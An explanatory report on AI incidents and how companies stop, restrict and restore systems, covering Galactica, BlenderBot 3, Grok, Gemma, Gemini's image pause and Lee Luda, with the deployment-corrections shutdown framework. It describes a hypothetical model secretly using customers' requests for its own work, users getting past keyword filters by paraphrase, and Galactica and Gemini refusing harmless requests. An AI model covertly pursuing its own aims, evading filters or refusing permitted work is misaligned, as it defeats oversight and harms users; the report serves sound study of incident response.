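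Owners were more likely to respond quickly to a complaint that had gone viral, and news coverage was often the turning point. Other factors the researchers list are a stated purpose that critics can attack, early public notice of the system, and lawmakers willing to write new rules.

The researchers noticed these patterns while comparing timelines and can't tell from them how much each factor matters. They chose well-documented cases, so campaigns that the press ignored were unlikely to be included, and 24 out of 40 does not mean that 60% of campaigns succeed. They relied entirely on public sources and suspect that some owners had unstated reasons, such as shareholder pressure or poor financial forecasts. They warn that their account may not fit newer generative systems. The factors are also hard to separate for chatbots, because a public chatbot is usually a stand-alone consumer product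 that anyone can test and screenshot.

### Galactica

Meta's Galactica had all of these characteristics. It was a family of language models for science, trained on 48 million papers, textbooks, lecture notes and other scientific texts. Meta put a public demo online in mid-November 2022. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, Meta promised that Galactica could summarise papers, solve maths problems, write encyclopaedia articles and code, and annotate molecules and proteins. The Galactica research paper reported that the models did better than several others on tests of toxicity and bias.

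Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, promised more on launch day, when he tweeted that a user could type a text and get "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". A Columbia University statistics blog quoted the tweet in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022).

Users soon found that Galactica could write convincing falsehoods. When one asked for an article about bears in space, it invented a Soviet bear named Bars that had flown on Sputnik 2, Futurism reported. Tristan Greene, a reporter at The Next Web, got it to write polished papers on the benefits of suicide, antisemitism and eating crushed glass. It also gave him instructions for making napalm in a bathtub, though Silicon UK noted that they were wrong. The computer scientist Willie Agnew found that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing,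 according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Like Microsoft's Zo, the demo blocked legitimate topics but still produced harmful text.

Scientists worried most about how authoritative Galactica's text looked. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned that the model could produce papers that seemed credible but were badly wrong, according to the newsletter *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*.

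Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, within three days of its launch. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces the company's statement, which thanked people for their feedback and said Meta had "paused the demo for now", without giving a reason. The models themselves remained available to researchers who wanted to study them or reproduce the paper's results.

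LeCun blamed critics for Galactica's removal. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" he tweeted. He also shared a post suggesting that people like Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, had caused the removal by abusing Galactica. In The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), LeCun describes the demo as a convenience, like a driving assistant in a car, rather than a finished product or a replacement for scientific thinking. Marcus took the quick removal as an admission that Meta had released Galactica too early.

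LeCun was right that some of the worst examples came from people trying to make the system fail, and some users who had found the demo useful lost easy access to it. But the driving assistant he compared it to is safe only if the driver can spot its mistakes, and fluent scientific prose makes mistakes harder to spot. He also made this modest comparison after advertising that the system could produce complete papers with references. The critics had no power to take the demo down, so the decision was Meta's.

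### Why BlenderBot 3 stayed online

Three months earlier, in August 2022, Meta had made the opposite choice with BlenderBot 3, a general-purpose chatbot it released with a public demo and the underlying model, code and datasets. Users soon got it to repeat stereotypes about Jews. In one screenshot reported by Fortune (2022), it described Jews as "overrepresented among America's super rich". It also called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "too creepy and manipulative", according to Government Technology's *How long did it take for Meta's new chatbot to start spewing*.

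Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the demo on 8 August, and Meta kept it online. According to Fortune, she called the offensive replies painful but argued that public demos were necessary for building better chatbots, and said Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. Government Technology reported an apparently later total of 260,000 conversations, with 0.11% of responses, or about one in 900, flagged as inappropriate. Even if each conversation contained only one response, there would be nearly 300 flagged responses, and some users who saw offensive replies probably didn't report them.

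Most of the factors Johnson and colleagues identified can't explain the difference, because both demos shared them. Both were stand-alone products for the public, anyone who accepted the terms could test them, and the worst results spread on Twitter and in the press within days.

Meta's promises for BlenderBot 3 and Galactica differed more. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that users had to be over 18, accept that the bot might make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke it. When the bot did offend people, Meta could say that it had warned them and that their feedback would help fix the problem. Galactica's false articles, however, contradicted the reason for using it. This fits Johnson and colleagues' finding that a clearly stated purpose gives critics something to attack, although they were mainly thinking of political purposes such as surveillance or cutting welfare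 costs.

Galactica and BlenderBot also differed in their critics and likely harm. Scientists, the people Galactica was supposed to help, were among those attacking it. A fake paper can circulate without any warning from the demo page, while a rude chatbot reply is easier to dismiss. ABC 17 News' *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive* reports Marcus's advice about BlenderBot, "don't take these things seriously", which would make little sense for a tool that writes scientific papers.

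Meta never explained which of these differences mattered, and the BlenderBot controversy may simply have made it less willing to endure another. Still, the two cases show a weakness in the earlier study, where a halt looks almost inevitable because all four chatbots went offline. BlenderBot 3 is *Incident 278* in the AI Incident Database, which Johnson and colleagues searched, but it is not among their 40 cases. It may not have qualified, since people could complain about its replies without asking Meta to abandon it.

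### How often a recorded incident ends in a stop

Later studies covered many more incidents, so they give a better idea of how often companies stop a system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models from different developers independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. He kept 1,213 and found no stop in roughly 80% of them.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues examined 9,705 records from three databases in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), using one news article per record. A language model found a reported response in 6,902 of the records and classified 6,893 of those. Depending on the database, 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified records mentioned a restriction or withdrawal, and 3.3% to 4.4% mentioned denial or avoidance. Including the records with no reported response would lower the share with a restriction or withdrawal to between 14% and 18%, although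 some of those records may not describe real incidents.

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for AI systems that organisations had abandoned and not brought back. They searched the recorded responses in 2,109 AIAAIC entries for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", and found 143 matches. After they removed cases that didn't involve an AI system and systems that had only been updated or had returned, 91 remained. Organisations had abandoned 85% of those systems after deployment, when the public could already have been harmed.

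| Study | Records | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | 1,213 | Incidents without a stop | About 80% |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 6,893 with a classified response | Restrictions and withdrawals, including announced ones | 19.5–25.2%, depending on the database |
| Chappidi and Singh | 2,109 | Lasting abandonment | 91, or 4.3% |

The results are compatible because the studies counted different things. Some stop or restriction seems to follow perhaps one in five recorded incidents, while lasting abandonment follows about one in 23. These figures may be too low for a scandal involving a well-known chatbot, because the databases also include incidents, such as deepfake scams, in which nobody can identify a product to switch off.

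The classifications are also imperfect. Popchanovska and colleagues counted OpenAI's decision to have ChatGPT remind people to take breaks as a restriction, but did not record one when the owner of the technology site CNET paused its AI-written articles. They relied on news reports and did not check whether companies carried out the measures they announced.

Companies also commonly respond by repairing the system. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found changes to an AI system's design in 112 incidents, or 10.57% of those it examined, and AI companies initiated the changes in 109 of these. Its examples of discontinued products and features include Tay and a FaceApp filter that critics accused of promoting racist beauty standards. Companies don't have to explain such decisions or stick to them, so it is often unclear whether a feature has been discontinued permanently.

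Official explanations are rarer still. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Only 48 had reports tagged as responses, and most of those 163 reports contained reactions from victims, politicians or other outsiders, or comments that journalists had obtained from the companies. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had made on its own initiative. These included Microsoft's apology for Tay and Google's statement about Gemini, but the study found that even the official statements contained little about what the companies had learned.

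Companies are no more open with investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them. Researchers therefore depend heavily on the press, and all these counts will miss any halt that no journalist notices.

### Questions to ask about a new controversy

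Most recorded incidents end without a stop, so an observer should expect none unless there are reasons to think otherwise. The answers to the following questions can make a halt seem more or less likely, though no study has turned them into a reliable probability.

- Can ordinary users see the fault and reproduce it? If anyone can repeat the prompt and get the same result, the company will struggle to deny the problem.
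- What else would stop working? A stand-alone demo is easier to remove than a model that many businesses depend on.
- Did the developer warn people about this fault, or promise the opposite? Meta could defend an offensive research chatbot more easily than a scientific tool that made things up.
- Who is complaining? Criticism from the intended users is harder to dismiss, and investors or major customers can add financial pressure.
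- Would a smaller change satisfy the critics? When users found signs of racial bias in Twitter's automatic image cropping, the company stopped using the cropping algorithm and kept the rest of the site. A smaller change won't satisfy people who object to the system's purpose, since more accurate surveillance is still surveillance.
- Is the company answering in public? After a tweet about Zoom's virtual backgrounds failing on darker skin went viral, Zoom invited its author to a private call. He came away convinced that the company was serious, but the public never learned what it had promised. Johnson and colleagues found that complaints settled privately were less likely to lead to a fix or an abandonment.
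- Does the owner refuse to act? If so, a stop may depend on a court or regulator, and the system could keep running for years while the case proceeds.

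## How a company responds in the first hours and days

A company that decides to act on a complaint must choose what to switch off, often before it knows what went wrong. O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed a procedure for this in *Deployment corrections* (2023), with measures ranging from minor restrictions on a model already in use to its complete shutdown. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mainly with catastrophes in mind, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. Most of the controls also work on a chatbot that posts racist abuse. The paper is an early proposal that borrows heavily from cybersecurity, and its three worked examples are hypothetical.

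### The four stages of a response

O'Brien and colleagues adapted their four stages from a guide to computer security incidents by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Before anything goes wrong, staff work out how the model could cause serious harm and decide what evidence would trigger a response. They then write an incident response plan that names the response team's members and the decisions each can make. The team should include lawyers and communications staff as well as engineers, and practise for the most likely and most damaging events. One sample trigger in the paper is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and move everyone else to an older version. A company worried about hate speech could set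 a similar trigger, such as 20 confirmed racist replies in an hour.

During monitoring and analysis, staff look for trouble in automated scans of prompts and replies, repeated tests of the model, user complaints, news reports and warnings from outside researchers. They have to separate real incidents from false alarms, which can far outnumber them on a popular service. In the earlier example, a chatbot gives 1,000 offensive answers among 100 million a day. If an automated scan caught all 1,000 but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless answers, staff would receive about 101,000 alerts a day, and only 1% of them would be real. Staff who see that many false alarms tend to start ignoring alerts. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as blocking a single reply, and a high one for a shutdown.

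Execution begins once staff confirm an incident. They judge its severity, alert any government agencies or other companies that need to know, and contain the damage. Containment stops the harm from spreading, while remediation removes its cause and usually takes longer, because staff must check that the repair works and hasn't introduced new faults. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, OpenAI quickly changed the system prompt, which curbed much of the model's flattery, and then removed the faulty model with a full rollback. Containment can also come too late, as when a user has circulated a pathogen design before the company closes their account, or when people have taken screenshots of a chatbot's post before the company deletes it.

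In recovery and follow-up, the company decides whether and how to restore service. It notifies customers, starting with those an interruption could endanger, and may offer refunds. A review then examines why the incident happened and why the company's preparations missed it.

### Five kinds of measure

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five kinds, which a company can combine. The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a company that has already built the controls.

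| Measure | When it fits | How fast it works | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Staff can identify the people causing harm, or the customers who most need access | Minutes | Blocked users, including any whom staff misidentify |
| Limits on frequency | The harm depends on volume, as with a flood of abusive posts | Minutes | Heavy users and businesses that send many requests |
| Limits on capabilities or features | One function or type of output causes the harm | Minutes or hours for a switch or filter, and often weeks for retraining | People who use the same function harmlessly |
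| Limits on uses | The model is too unreliable for certain jobs but acceptable for others | Days or longer, because staff must find customers who break the rule | Customers in the forbidden field |
| Full shutdown | Smaller measures can't contain the harm, or nobody knows the cause | Minutes | Everyone, especially customers with no substitute |

A company can block particular accounts or, more drastically, everyone not on an approved list. The list is useful when staff can't identify the attackers, because it lets emergency services keep working while the investigation continues.

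Frequency limits cap the number of prompts a person can send, or the number of people and applications that can use the model. They reduce the number of harmful replies and give staff time to check them, but they don't make any individual reply safer.

A company can limit a model's capabilities by filtering its replies, shortening the stretch of conversation it takes into account, preventing it from setting its own goals, or stopping customers from training it further. Retraining is a less certain remedy because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, rewarding a model for better answers steers it away from dangerous ones without removing the underlying ability.

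To limit how customers use a model, a company needs to know who they are and what they do with it. The company might, for instance, forbid using the model in self-driving cars, or prevent the model from browsing the web and operating other software.

A shutdown can mean removing the model from sale, cutting power to the computers that run it, or destroying the model. The company can also promise not to bring it back until independent reviewers agree. A shutdown is the measure most likely to break customers' products and drive those customers to a competitor, and in some industries a sudden loss of service could lead to deaths.

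Two of the invented incidents show how a company might choose between restricting access to a model and withdrawing it. In one, a developer raises the hourly limit on prompts, and political operatives use the extra capacity to campaign against a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in fields such as energy and emergency services. In the other, attackers find ways around a model's filters faster than staff can repair them. The developer considers keeping the model available to approved customers but realises that the attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

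### OpenAI's incident response plan

Companies had some of these tools before 2023. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI had already blocked users by IP address and taken an inaccurate product offline. They also cite Kevin Scott of Microsoft, who said preparation had reduced red tape when the company repaired its Bing chatbot after users complained.

OpenAI has since adopted an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it summarised in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The first warning may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a support ticket, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rank its severity and notify the relevant teams. Response teams then contain the incident and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. Afterwards, OpenAI makes longer-term repairs and may hold a retrospective to record lessons and unfinished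 work. The company also considers whether it must report the incident to the authorities or should contact anyone else.

Including support tickets and the press makes sense because outsiders were the first to document many of the faults in earlier scandals. The plan is also broad, so it could apply to a chatbot that insults people, although the summary doesn't give that example.

OpenAI's summary is vaguer than the 2023 proposal. It lists no severity levels or deadlines for acting on them, and it doesn't identify who can order a shutdown or describe fallbacks for customers. The retrospective takes place only "if needed", whereas O'Brien and colleagues recommend a review after incidents and suggest inviting auditors or even competitors. The full plan may cover these points, but outsiders can't use the summary to check whether OpenAI responded as quickly as it had intended.

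OpenAI and the paper both draw on older standards, so their similarities don't show that OpenAI used the paper. OpenAI cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and NIST's guidance on AI risk. As O'Brien and colleagues mention, NIST advises organisations on how to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that don't perform as intended. But it leaves companies to define a reasonable level of risk where no established guideline exists, so two companies could follow the same guidance and make opposite decisions about the same offensive chatbot.

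### Grok in July 2025

Grok replies publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network, when users mention its account, so people who never asked it anything can see its worst answers. In early 2025, xAI twice disowned changes to Grok's system prompt. The Irish Times' *How Elon Musk's rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale* describes the first, an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A user discovered it in February by asking Grok for its instructions. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

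In May, Grok denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users asked about something else. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reports that xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt and then published the prompt.

Outsiders could therefore see the next change. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and a few weeks later xAI rewrote Grok's instructions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. In the version uploaded on Sunday 6 July, xAI added new lines instructing Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

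By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It attacked an account with the surname Steinberg, remarked that the name was Jewish and repeated antisemitic stereotypes. When someone asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the supposed problem, its answer was Adolf Hitler. The Wall Street Journal reports that it also posted instructions for harming a named person.

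xAI, which had owned X since March, deleted many of the posts. NPR found that by Tuesday afternoon Grok seemed to have stopped answering in text and was producing only images, which it later stopped doing too. xAI also removed the line about politically incorrect claims. That evening, it said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The halt was only partial. Users could still talk to Grok in private, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

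On Wednesday 9 July, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on Friday 11 July, xAI published a fuller explanation and apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior". According to the company's timeline, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update accidentally restored old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account, which puts the halt at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. Staff had noticed the bad replies that morning, so Grok kept posting for at least about three hours after they knew.

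xAI looked for the cause through ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three of the restored lines. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. In an extremist thread, the company said, these lines led Grok to match the posts around it instead of refusing to join in.

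xAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it. The three lines did not include the one about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had published on 6 July and which NPR and others suspected was the cause. The timing favours xAI's account, because the worst posts came within hours of the accidental update and two days after the published change. However, xAI removed both sets of instructions, so the fact that the posts stopped doesn't show which set mattered more.

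The Irish Times quotes a former xAI employee who said staff were trying to force Grok towards a particular view without enough safety testing. It also quotes James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, who recommended regression testing, in which developers rerun established tests after each change to see whether anything has become worse. Even a short test using hostile threads from X might have exposed the fault on the night of 7 July, whichever instruction caused it.

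The scandal did not delay xAI's other plans. Musk launched a new version of Grok on Wednesday and announced on Thursday that the chatbot would soon be available in Tesla cars.

### Whether xAI's repairs lasted

xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Another problem appeared within days. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that Grok 4, the new version, had no surname, so it searched the web when users asked for one. It found a viral meme about the previous week's scandal and answered "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompts again. Removing the original instructions could not have prevented this, because the news about Grok had become part of the material it searched.

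A larger incident followed in March 2026, two months after a separate scandal over sexualised images. Users asked Grok for unrestrained "vulgar" comments, and it replied with racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism, as Elliott reports in *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*. It also falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which killed 97 people. Liverpool complained to X about Grok's posts, and Manchester United complained about its comments on the 1958 Munich air disaster, according to Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*.

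On 8 March, Reuters' *X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (2026) relayed a report that X's safety teams were urgently investigating the posts. X and xAI did not immediately comment. Many of the posts soon disappeared, but Elliott found that the company had announced no new protections against requests for vulgar content.

The March 2026 posts may not have come from the same fault as the July 2025 posts. In March, users openly asked for abuse, whereas in July Grok produced some of its Nazi references unprompted. xAI may have permanently removed the instructions it blamed. But it had also promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it, and such a filter should work whatever caused the model to write the reply. By March, the filter was either gone or too weak to stop racist posts about two religions. News reports can't show how many similar replies it blocked.

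### Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio

In 2025, Google responded to a complaint by ending one form of access to its Gemma family of models and keeping the others. Anyone can download Gemma's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google also offered Gemma in AI Studio, a website for developers.

On 30 October, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. When asked whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape, Gemma had generated a false accusation. Blackburn (2025) wrote that even the date of the election campaign in the story was wrong, and that Gemma's links led to error pages and unrelated articles. She told Google, "Shut it down until you can control it," and asked it to explain the failure by 6 November.

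Google removed Gemma from AI Studio the next night, Friday 31 October. Its announcement did not mention the senator's letter (Dataconomy, 2025). Google said that "non-developers" had been using Gemma in AI Studio to ask factual questions, although the site required people to state that they were developers. It also said that Gemma was not "meant for factual assistance or for consumers to use" (Nusca, 2025, *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*). Developers could still use the model through an application programming interface (API), which connects it to their own software (Android Authority, 2025, *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*).

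Google described the problem as the wrong people using Gemma, and closing the website where they could try it suited that problem. The restriction took effect quickly, and developers lost little more than a convenient place to try the model. But it did not correct the model's false answer, which a product built on Gemma could still repeat to the public.

Blackburn made this objection in a second letter, quoted in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from the senator's office. By her account, Google had replied that all language models invent facts and that removing Gemma from AI Studio had reduced the risk enough. She answered that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. She was right that Google could not recall those copies. By April 2026, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times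 and made over 100,000 variants, according to The Next Web (2026).

Blackburn's other arguments were weaker. She wrote that Google's Gemini chatbot did not invent the accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google knew how to prevent such errors. Gemini's better answer to one question doesn't show that Google could stop Gemma from inventing facts in general. Blackburn also accused Google's models of bias against conservatives. Her first letter gave examples involving herself and the activist Robby Starbuck but did not compare them with answers about other politicians.

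Google still offered later Gemma models in AI Studio after the removal. Its *Gemma 4*, published in April 2026, describes two sizes of the new version that developers could try there.

### Why responses go wrong

A response can stall if nobody on duty has the authority to switch the system off. In the third scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model begins giving irrelevant answers shortly after 1 a.m. because it is secretly using other customers' requests to do its own work. An automatic limit cuts off most customers when users mark 3% of the answers as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone is tampering with the requests, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them.

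Even in this well-prepared company, the automatic limit was slow to trigger. People saw only about a tenth of the faulty answers, because other software used the rest. Even if everyone who saw a faulty answer complained, complaints would reach 3% only when about 30% of all answers were faulty (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03).

Some companies let many employees halt production or sales. Any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord, and Amazon's customer service agents can withdraw a product after reports of defects. Giving more people this power will lead to more unnecessary halts, so it works best when the initial halt is brief and easy to reverse. For example, an AI company could let any duty manager pause a chatbot's public replies for an hour but require an executive's approval for a longer pause.

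Stopping a model may also leave customers with nothing to use in its place. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to stop a model once businesses have built it into their own services. Those businesses can keep an older model, conventional software or human staff ready to take over. The developer's contracts can reserve the right to interrupt service, since a guarantee of continuous service could push the developer to restore a dangerous model too soon. The developer should also check the fallback for the same fault. In the night-time scenario, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked that model for the fault.

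Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that stops its model may lose customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool some of these losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs.

If the weights are already public, the developer can no longer use most of these measures. O'Brien and colleagues limit their procedure to models that people reach through the developer's own systems. Someone who steals the weights can also escape the developer's controls. Most large services run in cloud companies' data centres, so those companies could still identify who is running a harmful copy and cut it off, but they couldn't do this for a small model on a laptop.

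A hurried fix may cover only the words in the complaint. In March 2026, Sky Sports saw some requests for "vulgar" comments go unanswered and suggested that xAI might have blocked certain terms. If so, users could have asked for the same abuse in other words, such as "don't hold back", which had appeared in one of the prompts that worked. In July 2025, users had noticed Grok's tirades in other languages too. Staff who test a fix should therefore try paraphrases and translations, along with harmless requests that contain the blocked word, such as a question about Vulgar Latin.

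Companies also lose credibility when they explain an incident before they understand it. Musk first said that users had manipulated Grok into making its July 2025 posts, but two days later xAI blamed its own update. The accounts partly overlap, because the update restored instructions that made Grok imitate the users around it. But Engadget reported that Grok had also made Nazi references without prompting. Early responses to the Tay and Tessa scandals also blamed outsiders. In the first hours, a company can say which posts it has removed and which features it has turned off without guessing at the cause.

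A company should also keep its chatbot from commenting on the incident. In July, Grok described its use of the name "MechaHitler" as "pure satire". In March, it told users that its Hillsborough post "doesn't qualify as hate speech under UK law". xAI had published its own apology through the same account, so readers could easily have mistaken Grok's statements for the company's position.

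## How a suspended product is repaired and returned

Restoring a suspended product takes much longer than switching it off. In 2024, Google took six months to bring back one feature of its Gemini chatbot. Scatter Lab, a South Korean startup, threw away the original model and data for its chatbot Lee Luda and took 21 months to bring the chatbot back.

### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to Gemini, using a separate model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black American Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Gemini also often refused to draw white people. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* reports that some people who asked for straight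 couples got gay couples. Conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people.

Google admitted on Wednesday 21 February that Gemini was "missing the mark", and on Thursday it paused all images of people. On Friday, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and a request for football players shouldn't always produce players of one ethnicity. But Google made no exception for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as scenes from a particular period. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and was refusing harmless requests as if they were sensitive.

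Google couldn't simply remove the tuning. As Axios explains, an image generator without such tuning tends to reproduce the stereotypes in its training data, and earlier generators had drawn chief executives as white men every time.

A narrower halt would also have been awkward. Blocking only historical requests would have made the model refuse more when it already refused too much, and loosening its refusals might have allowed more historically inaccurate images. Raghavan wrote that Google wanted neither to reject images of any group nor to produce inaccurate ones, and a complete pause stopped both. It also treated every group alike, which probably helped in a dispute about unequal treatment. However, users could no longer generate accurate images either.

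The following Tuesday, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a memo to staff. He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, stronger evaluations and red-teaming, and technical recommendations. NPR reported that he expected to relaunch the service within weeks.

Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in late August, but only for some users. Google's *New in Gemini* announced that everyone would get a new image model, Imagen 3, but that generating images of people would begin as an "early access version", in English, for subscribers to Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise. TechCentral.ie's *Google updates AI image generation tools after 'inaccuracy' incident* (2024) confirms that users had to pay to generate images of people.

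Besides changing the model, Google said it had made technical improvements, built better sets of test prompts, run red-teaming exercises and written clear product principles. Gemini still would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google published no scores from the new tests with the announcement, so outsiders could judge the repair only by trying Gemini themselves.

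### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab released the chatbot Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. More than 750,000 people talked to it in under three weeks. Many found its conversation unusually natural because it was trained on private chats from Science of Love, another Scatter Lab app. Users of that app uploaded their chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, and paid about $4.50 to learn whether the other person seemed to have romantic feelings for them. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* points out that the other person had not agreed to the upload and had no way of knowing about it.

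A week after the launch, a post about sexualising Luda appeared on a male-dominated forum and caused an outcry. Users circulated guides to making the bot obey sexual commands. Others found that it expressed hatred of lesbians and pregnant women. When a user asked about Black people, it replied, "They look disgusting", according to Asia Economy's *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* (Iruda is another spelling of Luda). Scatter Lab published a defensive statement on 8 January 2021 and kept the service running.

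Then the controversy spread to privacy. Science of Love's customers learned that Scatter Lab had used their chats, and users reported that Luda was giving out real names, addresses and bank details. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* reports that Scatter Lab announced the suspension on 11 January. The order of events suggests that the privacy complaints were the deciding factor, but they came so soon after the hate speech that nobody outside the company can be sure.

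Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, compared Luda to an "immature child" who had not yet learned which behaviour was disrespectful. The comparison was misleading because Luda, unlike Tay, did not learn from its conversations after release, so users who drew out hateful replies had not taught them to the bot. Kim gave a better explanation in an interview, *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (채, 2021). For about six months before the launch, Scatter Lab had tested Luda with some 2,000 people and banned the biased and violent keywords that came up. After the launch, 820,000 people, about 400 times as many, talked to it and found ways around the banned keywords.

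South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) investigated how Scatter Lab had obtained and used its data. On 28 April 2021, the PIPC imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of privacy law. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that the commission found Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without trying to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses. The company had also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database that Luda chose its replies from, so Luda could send strangers sentences that these women had written to people they loved.

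The company argued that users had consented because the terms for its apps mentioned "New Service Development". The PIPC ruled that users could not have understood from those words that the company would use their chats to build a chatbot. It also found that Scatter Lab had posted 1,431 messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, which revealed 22 names and 34 locations.

Kim disputed the accusation that Luda leaked personal details, saying that the company had removed all letters and numbers from the database and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or obscured. Whether the screenshots were authentic had no bearing on whether people had agreed to the use of their messages.

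The penalty came to about 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose chats the company had used. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered Scatter Lab to pay much more, up to 400,000 won to each plaintiff. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that the training was scientific research. Scatter Lab appealed, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

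By then the company had long since rebuilt Luda. It discarded the original data, asked the app's users for consent again, and trained a new version on data without specific gender or age information, as Asia Economy reports. Three people checked whether each doubtful sentence was discriminatory. The new Luda generated sentences instead of choosing from real messages, which removed the most direct way for one person's words to reach another.

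Scatter Lab then tested the new version against the previous one for about three weeks. According to Lee in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, the company judged 99.56% of Luda's replies in a random sample safe, above its target of 99%. It launched Luda 2.0 on its own platform on 27 October 2022, with a model that detected abusive messages and a system for penalizing senders.

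### The decisions behind a return

The company first has to find the cause. It should keep a copy of the faulty version so that staff can reproduce the problem and investigators can examine it. Scatter Lab handled this well. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reported in January 2021 that the company planned to destroy the database and the model only after the investigations had ended. Staff also need to check for more than one cause. If Google had corrected only Gemini's historically inaccurate images, the model would still have refused to draw white people.

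The developer next chooses between a patch and a rebuild. A patch makes sense when staff can separate the fault from the rest of the system and test the change on its own. But developers can easily patch a single embarrassing answer and miss the general fault. In February 2024, Gemini told a user that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. NPR later found that it answered the Stalin question with an account of the millions of deaths he caused. Google had apparently fixed that answer, but the new reply didn't show how Gemini would compare other dictators with other political movements.

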